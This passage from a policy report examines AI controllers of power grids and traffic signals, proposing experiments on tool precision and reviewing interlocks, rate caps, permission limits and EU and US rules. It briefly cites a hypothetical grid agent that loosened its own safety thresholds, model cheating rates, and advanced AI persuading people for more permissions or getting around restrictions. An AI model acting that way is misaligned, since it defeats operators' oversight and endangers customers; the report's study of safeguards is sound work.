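All these agents worked on software or websites, but utilities are also relying more on AI of various kinds. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, and that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a decision. This last point bears on the detection claim, but it concerns AI in general and would apply to a system that controlled whole districts as well as to one that controlled single homes.

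Researchers have tested language models on such work in simulation. LLMLight, a system for traffic signals, gives a model a written summary of the queues at an intersection, and the model picks which movements get the next green light. Its designers scored it on average travel time, queue length and waiting time, so the scores could hide a long wait for a driver on a side street, as in the earlier traffic studies. Grid-Agent, described in 2025, lets language models use switches, batteries and load cuts to relieve overloaded lines and correct voltages on simulated power networks. One agent plans the actions and another tries them in a sandbox, a safe copy of the system where it can undo them.

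The sandbox is useful for catching physical errors, such as a plan that overloads a line. But it would pass a plan that keeps every line within its limits by cutting off a patient's home, unless the test included the patient. Both systems were built to show that a language model can do the job, not to compare finer tools with coarser ones under a wrong objective. The grid coding agent that Marklund and colleagues describe has a wrong objective, but it is hypothetical.

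### An experiment on tool precision

The invented city could be used for a direct test, because the earlier calculation provides a benchmark. With the slightly wrong weights, a perfect optimiser causes about 25,000 units of harm when it controls feeder switches and 109,000 when it controls household switches.

In every run, an agent would get one tool, which disconnects whatever the agent lists. The tool would accept only feeder numbers in half the runs and household numbers in the other half. Both versions would refuse to cut more than the city's 10-megawatt shortfall, so the agent's authority would stay the same. Within each half, some agents would receive the wrong weights and others the correct ones. If the loss claim is right, the household tool will raise total harm under the wrong weights. Under the correct weights it should lower the harm. If it does not, the problem is probably that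 the agent struggles with a list of 10,000 households, rather than its objective.

Two more tests would separate properties that usually increase together. To test the effect of the number of tools, researchers could replace the single feeder tool with 100 tools, one for each feeder, without changing what the agent can do. To test the effect of authority, they could keep the unit fixed and let the agent cut up to 20 megawatts when only 10 are necessary.

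The agent should also have a supervisor to question, played by a person or a program that knows about the medical equipment but mentions it only when asked. This would test whether the agent uses its ability to ask questions, which is the main way it differs from a valve. An agent given a list of feeders has little reason to ask who lives where, but one given a list of households with names and addresses might ask. Finer tools could then make the agent safer even with the wrong weights. But the agent might equally run the weights through a sorting program without reading any customer's file, and reproduce the optimiser's 109,000.

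To test the concentration claim, researchers would record the harm to each household as well as the total. To test the detection claim, they would give the logs and a map of the outages to reviewers who do not know which tool the agent had, and time how long the reviewers take to find the mistake.

The test would need about 690 runs with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful runs from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. That is quite feasible, given that Vaid used more than 20,000 agents. The runs should cover many cities, with different errors in the weights, because repeating one city 690 times would mostly measure how an agent handles that city. They should also cover several models, because cheating rates as far apart as 0.8% and 62.8% suggest that a result for one model could easily fail to hold for another.

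## Engineering limits and legal rules for automated controllers

Operators can restrict a controller before anyone runs such an experiment. Engineers have long expected control programs to be wrong sometimes, so they build in limits that apply whatever the program's objective.

### Limits on the controller

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action no matter what the controller commands. In North American traffic signal cabinets, a separate monitor checks the voltage at the lamps and switches the intersection to flashing red if two conflicting directions get a green light at the same time. The monitor works even if the controller's reward is badly misspecified.

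Some of the clearest evidence for interlocks comes from medicine. Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had some of the same software errors, but its separate protective circuits stopped them from injuring anyone. The manufacturer had left those circuits out of the newer machine and relied on software instead.

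Interlocks address the loss claim because they limit how bad any single event can be. They do little about concentration, since the signal monitor would not stop a controller from keeping a side road at a red light all afternoon. Their main drawback is unnecessary trips, such as some of PG&E's fast-trip outages. They also fail if the controller can alter them, as when Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical grid agent loosened the safety thresholds.

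Engineers can also cap how fast settings change. Since 2022, Britain has required new home car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a schedule or remote command. If 100,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, all started when a cheap tariff began at midnight, demand would jump by 700 megawatts at once. The delay spreads that increase over ten minutes, so demand rises by a little over 1 megawatt per second. Drivers lose five minutes of charging on average, and can cancel the delay.

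A speed cap addresses the loss and detection claims by limiting how much a controller with a wrong objective can change before somebody checks, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies. But the same cap would be too slow in an emergency. At 100 disconnections an hour, the invented city's utility would need more than four days to cut 10 megawatts, whereas ERCOT ordered cuts a thousand times as large within about three hours. A utility could cap only its routine disconnections for debt, but the protection would then depend on what the utility chose to call an emergency.

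Staged release means giving a new program control of a small part of the network first. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers without staging it, crashing about 8.5 million of them and disrupting airlines and hospitals. If the update had gone first to 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging delays updates, which for security software means longer exposure to new attacks.

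Staging works less well against harm concentrated in a few households. If an error affects one household in 10,000, a pilot needs about 30,000 households to have a 95% chance of including even one affected household, and someone must still notice the error there. Volunteers also make a poor pilot group, because people who depend on medical equipment may be the least willing to join.

### Limits on what one household can lose

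A cap on each customer's loss directly addresses the concentration claim, and the utility doesn't need to know who is vulnerable to apply it. The appliance trial in Delhi and Mumbai had such a cap.

The invented city shows how a cap on outage length compares with a register of medical customers. Suppose the shortage lasts 24 hours, harm is proportional to the length of an outage, and the program still has its slightly wrong weights. With a three-hour cap, the program has to cut power to 80,000 households in eight shifts of 10,000, instead of keeping the same 10,000 off all day.

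| Limit | Dependent households cut off | Hours each one loses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 24 | 109,000 |
| Register listing 40% of dependent households | 600 | 24 | 69,400 |
| Three-hour cap | 1,000 | 3 | about 22,400 |
| Register and cap | 600 | 3 | about 17,400 |
| Lottery for the whole day | about 100 | 24 | 19,900 |

The cap removes about four-fifths of the harm even though the program still cuts off every dependent household. The benefit could be larger, because many home medical devices have batteries that last at least three hours. If the weights were correct, the cap would not raise total harm, because the program would spread the same outage hours over more ordinary households. But the utility would have to send 160,000 switching commands a day instead of 20,000, and Texas's smart-meter systems reportedly could not have handled even the smaller number.

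The register does poorly on its own because it is itself a proxy for who needs power. It misses people who need power but haven't registered, such as those who never heard of it or a patient who has just come home from hospital. Texas's lists of critical sites had the same fault when they omitted gas facilities. An incomplete register is still useful alongside a cap, and in this example the two together do better than the lottery, though neither does alone.

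Caps can be wrong too. If the three-hour limit applies to each outage instead of each day, a program could comply by restoring a home's power for one minute and then cutting it off again. Johannesburg gave each household the same free water allowance, so people in larger households had less water each.

Rotation spreads losses over time. Britain's plan for a severe electricity shortage would disconnect blocks of customers for three hours at a time. It can exempt major hospitals and other essential sites, but not an individual patient's home. The evidence for rotation is strongest in simulation, where Oluwasuji and colleagues' household rounds kept each home's time without power within an hour of the others'. In Texas, rotation broke down because utilities had too few circuits left to rotate. A lottery redrawn each day also spreads losses and has no ranking for an error to distort, but it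 ignores any correct information about who would suffer most.

A local override lets people cancel a command that affects them. It addresses both concentration and detection, because each cancellation is a sign that the program may have misjudged a home. It also reduces the saving, as in the Indian trial, and works only if somebody is at home, awake and able to use it. An override that needs the internet fails when a household loses all its power, because the router is off as well.

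### Restricting an AI system's tools and permissions

An AI agent can combine tools in ways nobody planned for, so limits on known actuators may not be enough. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose restricting an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They chose these because operators can already restrict them, whereas researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities, or what level of them, would let an AI system escape human control.

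The deployment context is where a system works and what it does there. Stix and colleagues contrast a military AI that transcribes archived documents with one that helps select targets. A similar contrast at a utility would be between an agent that summarises outage reports and one that chooses whom to cut off. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure among the high-stakes settings, where a malfunction could do severe damage and might spread before anyone can respond. They recommend checking how a failure could cascade through connected systems, and rejecting some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

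Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. They include what this report calls actuators. The operator should ask whether the task requires each affordance and consider every action it makes possible. An engineer can consider every action that a circuit breaker makes possible, but can hardly do the same for a web browser.

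Permissions then limit what the system may do with its affordances. An agent with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. They also advise weighing the benefit of each permission against the loss of human oversight, and reviewing all these limits periodically.

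Least privilege works well for an agent that answers billing questions, because it needs to read balances but not to disconnect anyone. It works less well for load shedding, where any household might be the right one to cut, so the minimum permission covers the whole city. The program in the invented city does all its damage with permissions that its task requires.

The proposal is also aimed at larger disasters than most of those in this report. Stix and colleagues set aside what they call "deviation", meaning harm that is fairly easy to contain and too small to count as a national event. Wrongly disconnecting fifty households would count as deviation, however badly each one suffered. Stix and colleagues still consider such harm worth preventing, and suggest that some cases may be early warnings of more serious harm.

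They support the restrictions with arguments rather than a practical test, and they acknowledge that the restrictions make AI less useful. They expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions over time, and think that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant further permissions or might find ways around the restrictions.

That pressure is a reason to set limits early. Pendleton and colleagues make a similar argument about infrastructure in their Carnegie paper, calling for safeguards before AI becomes so embedded that reversing course is impractical or too expensive. They note that a failed AI model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility could cut off water. AI also depends on the same power, water and telecommunications that it increasingly helps to run, so a failure in either could affect the other. They think the current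 investment boom can cover the cost of added resilience.

### Guidance from security agencies and grid bodies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries, as guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* lists its four principles: understand the risks of AI, consider where to use it, set up governance for it, and build safety and security into the systems that contain it.

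The risks that CISA names include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Drift can cause harm even when the objective is right. A model trained on a new pump may send the wrong commands once the pump has worn, and controlling each pump separately would not correct the model's predictions.

In North America, the reliability corporation NERC writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to record the approved configuration of important computer systems and track changes to it. A consultancy blog post, Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), warns that a supplier's update to an AI model can change how a tool behaves without changing the recorded configuration. The configuration is then a poor proxy for the tool's behaviour, and the utility might never review the change.

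NERC's newest AI-related proposals apply to data centres as electricity customers, not to AI as a controller. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the draft rules would cover computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November. A program that could switch off all 100,000 households in the invented city would control 100 megawatts, twice the 50-megawatt threshold, but the draft rules would not cover it because it is not a computing site.

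### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act classes these systems as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" (Recital 55).

The company that provides a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, and document the design. It must also build in automatic logs and human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs for at least six months. These measures address the detection claim, since logs can show which household lost power and oversight can let somebody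 intervene. A thorough risk assessment could also address concentration if it covers the patient at home.

However, infrastructure is exempt from two provisions that could expose concentrated harm. Article 27 requires many operators of high-risk systems to identify the groups of people a system is likely to affect, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. A household disconnected by an infrastructure AI therefore cannot use Article 86 to find out why.

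It can also be unclear whether a controller counts as a safety component. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from this category AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, had wanted a narrow definition, arguing that a broad one would add compliance work without improving safety.

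A program that sheds load to prevent a grid collapse probably has a safety purpose. One that disconnects people for unpaid bills does not, but a mistake could still endanger a patient. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify as high-risk because of its purpose or the consequences of its failure. It is unclear whether a wrong objective counts as a failure, since the invented city's program works exactly as its designers specified.

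The European Commission's draft guidelines define the category more narrowly for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the category includes a system only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its operator is an officially designated "critical entity".

In the examples in the European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure*, AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals is high-risk, but a system that only analyses traffic flow is not. AI that predicts power outages and warns a control room is also excluded, because it does not act by itself. A supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is excluded too, even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. The classification depends on a system's role and how directly it can cause harm, not on the size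 of the unit it controls.

None of the duties for infrastructure apply yet. The amendment postponed them from August 2026, and the European Union set these dates:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure safety component that enters use on or after 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
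| Other existing system | Only after a significant change in its design |

A private utility could therefore install a load-shedding program in November 2027 and never come under these duties, as long as it did not significantly change the program's design. It is unclear whether replacing feeder switches with household switches would be such a change. If so, finer control could trigger the duties, although the Act does not mention granularity.

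### Rules that protect one person at a time

Some older consumer rules come closer to regulating precision. Ofgem's conditions on switching a British home to prepayment apply to each household, and Minnesota's four-minute limit on waits at ramp meters similarly applies to each driver. Both rules limit what a controller may do to one person, which a rule based on megawatts or sector cannot do, but neither measures how finely the controller can act.

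Lawmakers could instead impose stricter duties on finer-grained control, for example by requiring an audit of any program that ranks individual homes for disconnection. This rule would cover the invented city's program, but it would also add work for a utility that switches homes individually to keep patients supplied, as Farmersville did. A utility that blacked out whole feeders would avoid the audit. A limit on each household's loss would apply to both utilities.
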